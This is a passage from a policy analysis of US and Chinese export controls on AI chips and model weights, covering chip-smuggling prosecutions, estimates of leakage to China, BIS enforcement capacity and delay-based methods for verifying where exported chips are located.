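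The two accounts could lead to different predictions about the future. If the controls work mainly through power over hubs, they should weaken as China builds its own machines and design software, even if BIS hires more inspectors. If they work mainly through policing, the number of diverted chips should depend on the number of inspectors and the help of local customs services, whatever happens to market shares. Both accounts are probably true of different stages, since power over hubs determines how many advanced chips exist for anyone to buy and policing affects where they go.

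### The American classification for weights

Weights have no equivalent of TSMC, but BIS still tried to put them on the control list. On 15 January 2025, in a rule on the worldwide spread of AI, it created classification 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology) to cover the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so 20,000 of them running at 40 per cent of peak would take about 146 days to reach that threshold.

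The rule also left out the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open one. BIS thus accepted that it could not usefully restrict a model when foreigners could already download a better one. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reported that BIS judged the economic and social benefits of advanced open models to outweigh the threat. The same article describes the rule's broadest claim, which covered weights that a company anywhere in the world had trained on American chips. The United States extended its jurisdiction from American machines to the Taiwanese chips made with them, and then to the weights that a laboratory in Riyadh or Paris might train on those chips.

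Enforcing this classification would have been hard. Only the developer counts the operations during a training run. An outsider can estimate them from the number of chips, the time and the electricity used, but only after finding the right data centre. In practice, the classification would have required a handful of companies to guard their files and apply for a licence before moving them. BIS would already have known most of these companies, so the requirement might have been workable.

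The rule was never tested. Its main obligations were to begin on 15 May 2025, but that week BIS announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to a change of administration and to protests from industry and American partners, and describes the uncertainty that followed about which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed 4E091 from the list after twenty-two months. In it, BIS states that it had never enforced the earlier rule.

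Repeal of a rule that the government cannot enforce would count against the prediction that legal claims grow faster than the means of enforcing them. The repeal of 4E091 is not a clear case, because the reasons for it seem to have been commercial and diplomatic, and the government had not tried and failed to enforce the classification. Nor did the American claim over models shrink overall, since the June 2026 order to Anthropic widened it beyond what 4E091 had covered. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called it novel both to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export. The order is also less predictable than 4E091, which published a numerical threshold, because it was addressed to one firm and gives other developers no threshold to go by.

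### China's draft of October 2026

China addresses the same problem with its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. According to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2025), companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and may export everything else after registering the contract. In the catalogue's best-known use, in August 2020, the ministry added technology for personalised recommendations weeks after the Trump administration ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance then applied for an export licence. The control was enforceable because a company cannot sell a large subsidiary in secret.

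On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision that would add forty technologies to China's export controls. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. Fourteen would go on the prohibited list, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and twenty-six on the restricted list, including AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, also lists as prohibited the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

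For ordinary large models, the test is size. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), on the website of the Chinese business magazine Caixin, gives the threshold as two trillion parameters, or weights. Saillofest (2026) reports in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* that the draft covers weights and source code but leaves the threshold to the final text. He cites a Bloomberg report that a model could also be covered if it ranks among the world's top ten on performance and safety tests. Both accounts give the figure of two trillion, but they disagree about whether it is already in the draft.

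Anyone who has a model's file can count its parameters, but cannot tell from the file how many operations were spent on training, which is what the American test measures. A laboratory could easily stay under a parameter limit, however, by stopping at 1.9 trillion, much as Nvidia stopped at 2,368, and a smaller model trained longer or on better data may outperform a bigger one. A ranking would cover that smaller model, but somebody has to choose the tests, and a model's rank changes when a competitor releases something better, so a company signing a contract in March might not know whether it will need a licence in June.

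China's commerce ministry treats an act as an export if it moves restricted technology out of China. Its spokesperson explains this test in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript from the state broadcaster's news service. Installing a restricted model on systems abroad is an export, but a Chinese company that installs it on its own cloud abroad can get an automatic licence because the risk is easier to control there. Offering the same model to foreigners through a programming interface, an app, a website or a software subscription is not a technology export.

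So far, the line depends on who has custody of the weights. The provider may sell a model's answers to foreigners as long as it keeps the weights, and has an easier time if it moves them but keeps control of the machine they run on. The last item on the ministry's list breaks this pattern by also exempting lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, which puts weights in foreign hands when the user is abroad. The ministry presumably cares about the full model and not a compressed one, but the spokesperson did not say how small a model must be to count as lightweight.

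Technology already in the public domain, through an open release or an academic paper, stays outside the controls. *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), in China's official science newspaper 科技日报, described Kimi K3 in July as the world's largest open model. At 2.8 trillion parameters it would easily meet the size test for control, but an open release that came before the draft would not need a licence. Future open releases of restricted models do count as exports, but they qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as more or less immediate on application. Chinese firms can also use automatic licences for data centres they build and run abroad, for having chips manufactured abroad, for joint research using foreign resources and for work on international standards.

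Oddly, a company that installs its model for one bank in Dubai may face a full review, while a company that releases the same model worldwide only has to file a form. If the ministries' main aim were to keep the technology secret, they would have done the reverse. Their stated purpose is to support open-source development while limiting dangerous uses. The form still gives officials notice before publication, the last point at which they can stop a release. They could also withdraw the automatic licence later without needing a new power.

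The only part already in force is a temporary duty to register, which *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (吴, 2026) describes. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and the duty extends to exports already under way. Three kinds of event trigger it: transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing technology in China for use abroad, and a change that puts the technology's owner or actual controller outside China. The ministry can add others by notice. The exporter decides whether its technology is on the list and enters the two parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The wording does not make it obvious whether an open licence, which lets anyone anywhere use the weights, counts as a licence for use abroad.

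The third trigger covers transfers of control in which no files move. If a foreign company buys a Chinese AI developer, the weights can stay on the same servers in Hangzhou while control over them passes abroad. Beijing had worried about such purchases before. Caixin reported in April 2026 that the state planning commission had demanded that Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents, be reversed.

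Public comments closed on 15 November, and the registration duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect. Of the earlier drafts, one from December 2022 became final a year later, and one from January 2025 became final that July. At a similar pace, the new list would arrive in the spring of 2027 at the earliest, and the threshold could still change.

### Where a file crosses the border

The general definition of an export in American law covers model weights even when no special classification does. Sending technology out of the country is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Since 2016, however, the regulations have excluded sending or storing unclassified technology abroad under strong end-to-end encryption, provided the sender does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo.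 Giving a foreign person the key, knowing that this will release the contents, does count as an export. For a file, American law therefore places the border roughly where a foreign person becomes able to read it. Chinese law follows the territorial border more closely, with exceptions for transfers in which a Chinese company stays in control.

| Event | United States, December 2026 | China, draft of October 2026 |
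|---|---|---|
| A foreigner downloads weights that are already public | Outside the regulations | Outside the controls |
| A company publishes new weights | Outside the regulations once public | An export, with an automatic licence |
| A company installs weights on a foreign customer's servers | An export, but no licence rule specific to weights | An export that needs a licence if the model is restricted |
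| A company installs weights on its own servers abroad | An export if someone abroad can read them, with the same gap | An export, with an automatic licence |
| A foreigner queries a hosted model | An export under the order of June 2026 | Not a technology export |
| A foreign company buys the developer | Not an export by itself; a separate review of foreign investment applies | Registration already required for listed technology |

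Each definition calls for different evidence. Under the American one, officials need to know who could open the file, which they can learn from a company's access logs, key management and staff nationalities. The company has these records, and BIS can demand them. Foreigners who use a published model leave no such records with the developer, and American law isn't meant to regulate them.

The Chinese draft suits commercial deals because a contract, a payment from abroad and a change of shareholders leave records with banks, tax offices and company registers as well as with the seller. An official can therefore check a registration against records the exporter did not write. The draft also covers know-how more broadly than American law does, and products less broadly. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists AI chip design among the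 controlled technologies but notes that products made with listed technologies can generally be exported freely. The American foreign direct product rule, by contrast, extends controls on American know-how to products that foreign companies make with it abroad.

Neither definition helps officials much against theft, because thieves do not register contracts or apply for licences. Copying the weights is also already a crime in both countries, whether or not it counts as an export. The definitions do add a duty on the company that holds the weights, and the American one may allow a second charge against an insider who hands them over.

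## Keeping chips from being diverted

Stopping diversion depends on someone noticing it. Definitions do little to help, because people who send servers to forbidden buyers already know that they are breaking the rules. On the way to the declared buyer, a controlled server and its chips pass through a chip maker, a server maker, often a distributor, a freight company and at least one customs service, and an inspector may visit the buyer afterwards. Any of them could stop a diversion, but most rely on someone else's records.

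### From the factory to the declared buyer

Nvidia has the first chance to stop diversion, since it decides which companies receive its chips. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the chief executive's written testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December, describes a global team that checks proposed sales for warning signs. But Nvidia sells largely through server makers and distributors, so it often learns the final buyer's name from somebody who wants the sale to go through. A mistake may become apparent only when a chip turns up in China and its serial number is traced to the original customer.

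The server maker usually knows the buyer better and can audit it. The largest failure that American prosecutors have described happened at this stage. In March 2026 they charged three men over servers built by the American company Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of these servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and posed as the end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

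One of the three, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of the manufacturer. If the allegations are true, its compliance team was checking a customer whose orders he had arranged. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the team carried out an audit in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left for China. Auditors could expose a replica by switching it on, but not by counting boxes and reading labels.

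A distributor whose chips are diverted may have made only a domestic sale. In a case brought in Houston, a Texas businessman named Alan Hao Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to the plea agreement described in The Wire China. Lenovo says that this was a standard domestic sale and that the customer had falsified its identity, paperwork and assurances. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the US attorney in Houston, who called Hsu's company, Hao Global, a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". A seller doesn't need help from officials to notice that such a firm has placed an order of that size. Banks also had a chance to notice something wrong, because Hsu and his company received more than $50 million by wire from China. The decisive deception took place inside the United States, before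 the chips reached a border, which fits the link Krasner draws between border control and domestic control.

Freight companies and customs officers see a box and a declaration. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, on the same investigation, alleges that shipping papers described the processors as generic computer parts, though officials detained some of the goods. In a Los Angeles case, the boxes were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Shipments there required no licence at the time, so an officer who checked the papers would not have found one missing. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for most such shipments. When checks at this stage fail, the evidence tends to appear in another country's records. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers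 containing Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China.

The last chance to catch diversion is what BIS calls an end-use check, in which an inspector visits the buyer. The visit normally requires the host government's consent and some notice to the company. In the Super Micro-related case, prosecutors allege that before one visit the group set out some of the replicas it had shown to the manufacturer's auditors. EconoTimes dates the preparations to 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection. Security cameras recorded them, and the recording became evidence.

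Six checks on a shipment give much less protection if they all rely on the same false document. If each check caught 30 per cent of diverted shipments independently of the others, the chance of a shipment getting past all six would be 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 per cent. If all six accept the same forged statement about the end user, they work as a single check, and 70 per cent of the shipments get through. A seventh check would help more if it used evidence that the buyer did not supply, such as bank records, another country's customs data or the location of the chip itself.

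### The prosecutions

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). A case announced in August 2025 concerned two people accused of shipping chips to China through Malaysia (Department of Justice, 2025). *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Department of Justice) concerns four defendants living in the United States, one of whom used a Florida property firm as the buyer. *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (Department of Justice) concerns an alleged attempt to buy chips from a California hardware company and send them through Thailand. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (Department of Justice, 2026) covers the largest case of the autumn.

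| Case and date of announcement | Sum that prosecutors name | Charges | Pleas and court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa, November 2025 (four people) | $3.89 million in payments from China; 400 A100 chips exported | Conspiracy to export chips illegally | Four people charged |
| Houston, December 2025 (Hsu, Hao Global, Benlin Yuan, Fanyue Gong) | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported; over $50 million in chips and cash seized | Smuggling and unlawful export (Hsu and Hao Global); conspiracy (Yuan and Gong) | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; Yuan and Gong were in custody in December 2025 |
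| Super Micro-related, March 2026 (Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun) | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty, with sentencing in September 2027; Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027; Chang is at large |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Millions of dollars of chips sought | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | Three people charged |
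| Greg Lui, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Three counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |

Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun, a broker from Taiwan, pleaded guilty to four counts. EconoTimes adds that his agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His cooperation may be more useful than his sentence, since brokers know buyers who do not appear in customs records.

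Dennis adds up the sums in four of the cases (Tampa, Houston, Lui and the Super Micro-related one) and gets about $974 million. The total combines diverted servers, attempted exports, the full value of one scheme and, for Tampa, only the payments received. It is an incomplete measure of leakage because it covers only what investigators found, and it is not a strict minimum because some of the goods were never exported.

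CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates Lui's alleged exports to 2023 to 2024, so the arrest came about two years after the last of them. The Houston network stopped operating in May 2025, and its first guilty pleas came five months later. Prosecution can punish smugglers and deter others, but it rarely recovers chips already in use in a Chinese data centre, where they may stay useful for four or five years.

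### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, has been slower still. The Department of Commerce opened it in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

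Singapore's police found no offence, but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Such a finding does not clear a company under American law, because sending a chip on without an American licence is not automatically a crime in Singapore. The United States claims authority over the chips wherever they are, but it needed officers of a state with different laws to inspect them.

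Megaspeed was also a main subject when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

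This was a change from May 2025, when Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The *Letter to Committee Chairs*, which called for a congressional hearing, criticizes him for that remark. His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had strong reasons to deny it, but he did not say how much there is. His written statement says that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. Both claims could be true even if Nvidia had unknowingly supplied a smuggler.

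The statement also concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces Scott's opening remarks, in which he instead asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang. The relationship bears on enforcement because the chip maker's judgement of its own customers is the first check against diversion, and officials cannot easily see how it reaches that judgement.

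### Permission is not leakage

Many advanced American chips are in China because the United States allowed them to go there. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its Chinese H20 revenue in return for export licences. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the government. The rule on case-by-case review followed in January 2026.

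In Krasner's terms, these sales show a state using its interdependence sovereignty, because officials decided what could cross the border and the goods crossed on the terms they set. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the policy itself when she complained about why "our government let him do that". She may be right that the policy is dangerous, but that would not mean the state had failed to control what crossed its border.

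The H20 is also evidence that the control works on lawful trade. When BIS imposed its licence requirement by letter in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips and orders it could no longer use as planned. It then told investors to expect about $8 billion less in H20 sales in the next quarter.

The same model of chip can be legal to export by one route and illegal by another. The Wire China noted that the Justice Department announced the Houston case on the day the government said it would allow sales of a chip that the network had smuggled. Hsu's guilty plea still stands, because the offence was exporting without a licence. Allowing sales can reduce smuggling, since a Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. It can also make enforcement harder, because an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer proof that somebody broke the law.

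China has its own control over the same flow of chips. In 2025 its authorities discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, partly to help domestic suppliers. American chip sales to China can therefore fall because of Chinese import policy, so a fall does not by itself prove that American export controls work.

### How many chips get through

In the best-known estimate, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They inferred the range from press reports and other market evidence because nobody has a count. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so the median should carry little weight on its own.

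It can still be used to calculate a leakage rate, meaning smuggled chips as a share of all the AI chips China obtained in the year. The consultancy SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver about a million H20s to China in 2024, and the *Financial Times* put Huawei's output of its main AI processor at 200,000. That processor had a TPP of about 5,000, close to the A100's. The calculation treats every smuggled chip as an H100 and leaves out smaller Chinese makers.

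| Chips obtained in 2024 | Number | TPP per chip | Total TPP (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, counted as H100s | 140,000 | 15,840 | 2.2 |
| H20s sold lawfully | 1,000,000 | 2,368 | 2.4 |
| Huawei processors | 200,000 | about 5,000 | 1.0 |
| All | 1,340,000 | | 5.6 |

Smuggled chips make up about 10 per cent of the total by number and about 40 per cent by processing power. Their share of processing power would be between 4 and 5 per cent if 10,000 chips were smuggled, and nearly 60 per cent if 300,000 were. It would also be lower if many of the chips were older models, like the A100s in the Tampa case. Their share would be only around a tenth by memory speed, because the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100. Chinese companies could therefore depend on smuggling much more for training models than for running them.

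The control shrank the lawful part of the total, so a high share does not show that it has failed. The earlier prediction was that forbidden buyers would get less than half of the computing power they would have bought freely. The 5.6 billion in the table equals about 350,000 H100s, so the prediction holds for 2024 only if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought more than 700,000. The four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million chips of that generation that year, by Nvidia's count. It is plausible but not certain that Chinese companies would have bought more than half as many, particularly as Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers in 2024.

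The *Letter to Committee Chairs* cites a July 2025 *Financial Times* report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China illegally in the three months after the April restrictions. The newspaper based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew of the deals. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in a quarter, so smuggling replaced about an eighth of the lost trade by value. This comparison does not require guessing Chinese demand for H100s.

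Smuggling replaced a larger share of the lost H20 sales in computing power than in dollars. Suppose that smugglers charged $60,000 for each B200, the chip that dominated the reported trade, and that its total processing performance (TPP) is 36,000. Then $1 billion bought about 16,700 B200s with a combined TPP of 0.6 billion. The $8 billion in lost sales would have bought 667,000 H20s at about $12,000 each, with a combined TPP of 1.6 billion. On these assumptions, smuggling replaced a little over a third of the lost computing power.

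Court documents published in 2026 suggest that the newspaper's figure of $1 billion for all schemes over three months may be too low. The Super Micro-related indictment describes $510 million of servers from a single alleged scheme in about three weeks, at its busiest. If a server costs $30,000 to $50,000 for each chip inside it, those servers contained roughly 10,000 to 17,000 chips, or at least 3,400 a week. That is more than the CNAS median estimate for all smuggling in 2024, which averages about 2,700 chips a week. The indictment and the newspaper's figure cover overlapping weeks and may include some of the same machines, so they cannot simply be added together.

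### The agency and the trade

BIS had a budget of about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025 and fewer than 600 employees. Its staff also process licences and police exports of machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and many other goods. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $115 billion in the year to January 2025, roughly six hundred times BIS's annual budget. In three weeks, one network allegedly diverted servers worth more than two and a half times that budget.

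The comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because BIS does not need to follow every sale, and the FBI, customs officers and prosecutors all worked on the cases above. The shortage is most serious abroad. As late as 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the alleged routes ran. The agency carries out between 1,000 and 2,000 end-use checks a year worldwide, covering every kind of controlled good. Even if it used a fifth of them on AI servers, inspectors would reach only a few hundred sites, probably once each.

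Congress raised BIS's budget to $235 million for 2026, an increase of 23 per cent. The joint statement on Megaspeed also says that monetary penalties across all export control cases are eighteen times higher under the Trump administration than they were under the Biden administration. A large fine gives a manufacturer a reason to have its own staff check more carefully, at no cost to BIS. But one or two big settlements can sharply raise total penalties, so the increase does not measure how many chips the agency caught.

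### Porous controls that still cost something

Critics argue that the export controls have many gaps. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* describes a letter that Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren sent after the Super Micro-related charges. They asked the Commerce Department to halt sales of Nvidia's chips and servers to China and Southeast Asian countries, and disputed the company's claim that it had not known about diversion. The critics have considerable evidence. Prosecutors allege diversion in the hundreds of millions of dollars, the Megaspeed inquiry has lasted two years without a charge, and two sets of checks in the Super Micro-related case encountered the same replicas. Shipments of that size could equip a large data centre, which would count against the prediction of limited leakage if smuggled chips were also cheap.

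In 2025 the *Financial Times* found smuggled servers with eight B200s on sale in China at about 50 per cent above the usual American price. Buyers also go without an ordinary warranty and risk losing the goods on the way. This supports the first prediction, that chips leak but cost forbidden buyers much more. The premium is modest for contraband, though. If chips make up half of a data centre's budget, the premium adds about a quarter to the total, which a well-funded laboratory could pay. For such a laboratory the control works more like a tax than a ban, except that the laboratory cannot be sure of getting as many chips as it wants when it wants them.

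The price evidence is therefore still consistent with the first prediction, but the quantity evidence consists of estimates that could be wrong by a factor of several. If prosecutors prove the larger allegations, the case for "less than half" would weaken, because the diverted trade would be larger than any published estimate assumed. A fall in the Chinese price premium would give an earlier warning than a court judgment, unless licensed H200 sales caused it.

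The critics' evidence better supports another prediction, that legal claims grow faster than the means of enforcing them. BIS rewrote its chip rules in 2023 and twice more in January 2025 while its budget stayed flat, and its officer in Southeast Asia had more transactions to watch after each change. The budget increase for 2026 and the series of prosecutions are evidence against this prediction. So far, though, they are small compared with the work added by the November 2026 rule, which requires BIS to decide on licences for five more countries.

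## Checking where chips are after export

A customs officer sees a chip once, but the chip works for four or five years. Governments used to be able to learn very little about it during that time. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described smuggling AI chips as straightforward and said there was no way to know a chip's location or owner after export. To check on an exported chip, a government can send inspectors, require reports from the buyer, or have the chip prove its location.

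### Inspectors and inventories

An inspector visiting a data centre needs a list of the chips that should be there, and BIS often has no good one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that licence applications and export filings show how many chips went to a buyer over time, but not how many the buyer still has. BIS does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres with a special pre-approved status. These reports cost the government almost nothing, but buyers write them, including any who have resold their chips, so they are useful mainly as something for an inspector to check.

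An inspector with a reliable list of the chips at a site can check them quickly. If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who picks 29 serial numbers at random from the list has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.9<sup>29</sup> is 0.95. This assumes that the inspector can tell a chip from a replica, which the auditors in the Super Micro-related case allegedly could not. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that machines work, to look for tampered labels and to check the identity of everyone who shows them round, because one defendant in that case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

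Travel and staff make visits expensive, so the paper suggests two cheaper substitutes. In a video inspection, an auditor directs employees around the building by live camera and gives them unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack, to expose a recorded or AI-generated feed. In a random return request, BIS names a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to an American embassy or consulate. Data centres already remove chips routinely to replace faulty ones. A smuggler could still fly a chip from Shenzhen back to Malaysia within two days, but doing so repeatedly would be expensive, and each trip would risk a customs search.

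All of these methods check what the owner has declared. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector of declared data centres could notice that chips were missing but would not visit the undeclared data centre that received them.

### How a delay check works

A delay-based check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, and a chip with a secret key that nobody can copy out of it. The check then has five steps:

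1. The landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip.
5. The server multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

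The server has to send a new random number each time, or the owner could place a device nearby that sends prepared replies. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres of the server.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables do not run straight, routers add delay, and signing takes time. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, even a chip in the same room as the server can prove only that it is within 500 kilometres. The server can safely subtract the signing time only if it knows the fastest the chip could sign. A useful check therefore needs fast signing as well as nearby servers.

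A 10-millisecond reply shows that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, and whether that is precise enough depends on where the server is. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away (leaving aside small islands in the South China Sea), so such a reply to a server in Singapore comfortably rules it out. The same reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out southern Yunnan, which is only about 830 kilometres away.

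| Landmark server | Nearest province of mainland China | Distance (km) | Reply must arrive within, if signals travel by fibre (ms) | Reply must arrive within, if signals travel at full light speed (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 1,970 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| Kuala Lumpur | Hainan | 1,870 | 18.7 | 12.5 |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Taipei | Fujian | 180 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The last column allows for an adversary whose connection is faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals cover about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and trading firms already use microwave links between cities to save a few milliseconds. A careful regulator would use the limit in this column. Several servers can also test the same chip, which must lie inside all the resulting circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method and notes that users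 close to a border with a controlled country may need unusually accurate checks.

### What a reply proves, and what silence proves

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server. An owner can add delay but cannot remove the travel time, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot appear to be in Kuala Lumpur by sending its replies through a computer there. A slow reply is almost no evidence of where the chip is, because the chip may be far away or on a congested network. Congestion only adds delay, so the server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result.

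Avellar and Grunewald list deliberately slowing a chip's replies as a way to evade a location check. This works only if the authorities treat a slow reply as harmless. If each chip must prove it is close to its registered site, adding delay doesn't help a smuggler.

The check also cannot locate a chip that is in a crate or warehouse, or one that its owner has disconnected from the network. A missing reply counts as evidence only if officials know that the chip should be responding, which requires a registry of chips, owners and sites, and a deadline for each new chip's first reply. With such a registry, officials would have seen that the 7,000 chips in the Houston case never came online at any declared address. However, a delay check cannot recover a missing chip or show who is using a chip that is where it should be.

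The check fails if the owner can extract the chip's secret key, because a cheap computer in Malaysia can then answer for a chip in China. If the key sits in a separate part on the circuit board, a smuggler can leave that part behind and move the chip. The firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, must not sign for anyone who tampers with it or let the owner reinstall an older version with a known flaw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that the H100 seems to have such protection but probably not in a secure enough form, so new chips might be necessary. It expected location tracking by delay to take two to four years and rated its precision as relatively low.

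Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic and think the method could work within about a year. They report that a rudimentary version has already worked on H100s, but they give no error rates. A prototype on a cooperative owner's chip does not contradict the earlier doubts, which concern owners who can tamper with the chip directly, perhaps with a government's help. The check can cover chips already abroad if it needs only firmware, but it will cover only future sales if it needs new hardware.

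The paper puts firmware development at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most about 5 per cent of BIS's 2026 budget. Following up alarms could cost more. If officials tested 100,000 chips every day and one in 100,000 failed despite being where it should be, there would be 365 false alarms a year, while BIS carries out only 1,000 to 2,000 end-use checks of all kinds a year. Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks for initial detection and keep site visits for high-risk exports and suspicious cases.

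### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in; The Standard reproduces the story as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia said then that customers would choose whether to install the wider product, which would monitor their chips' use, errors and temperatures.

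The choice has since narrowed. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small share of the total, since the four largest American cloud companies alone bought 1.3 million chips of one generation in 2024. The requirement also does not apply to a shell company that buys through a distributor and never claims to run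 a cloud.

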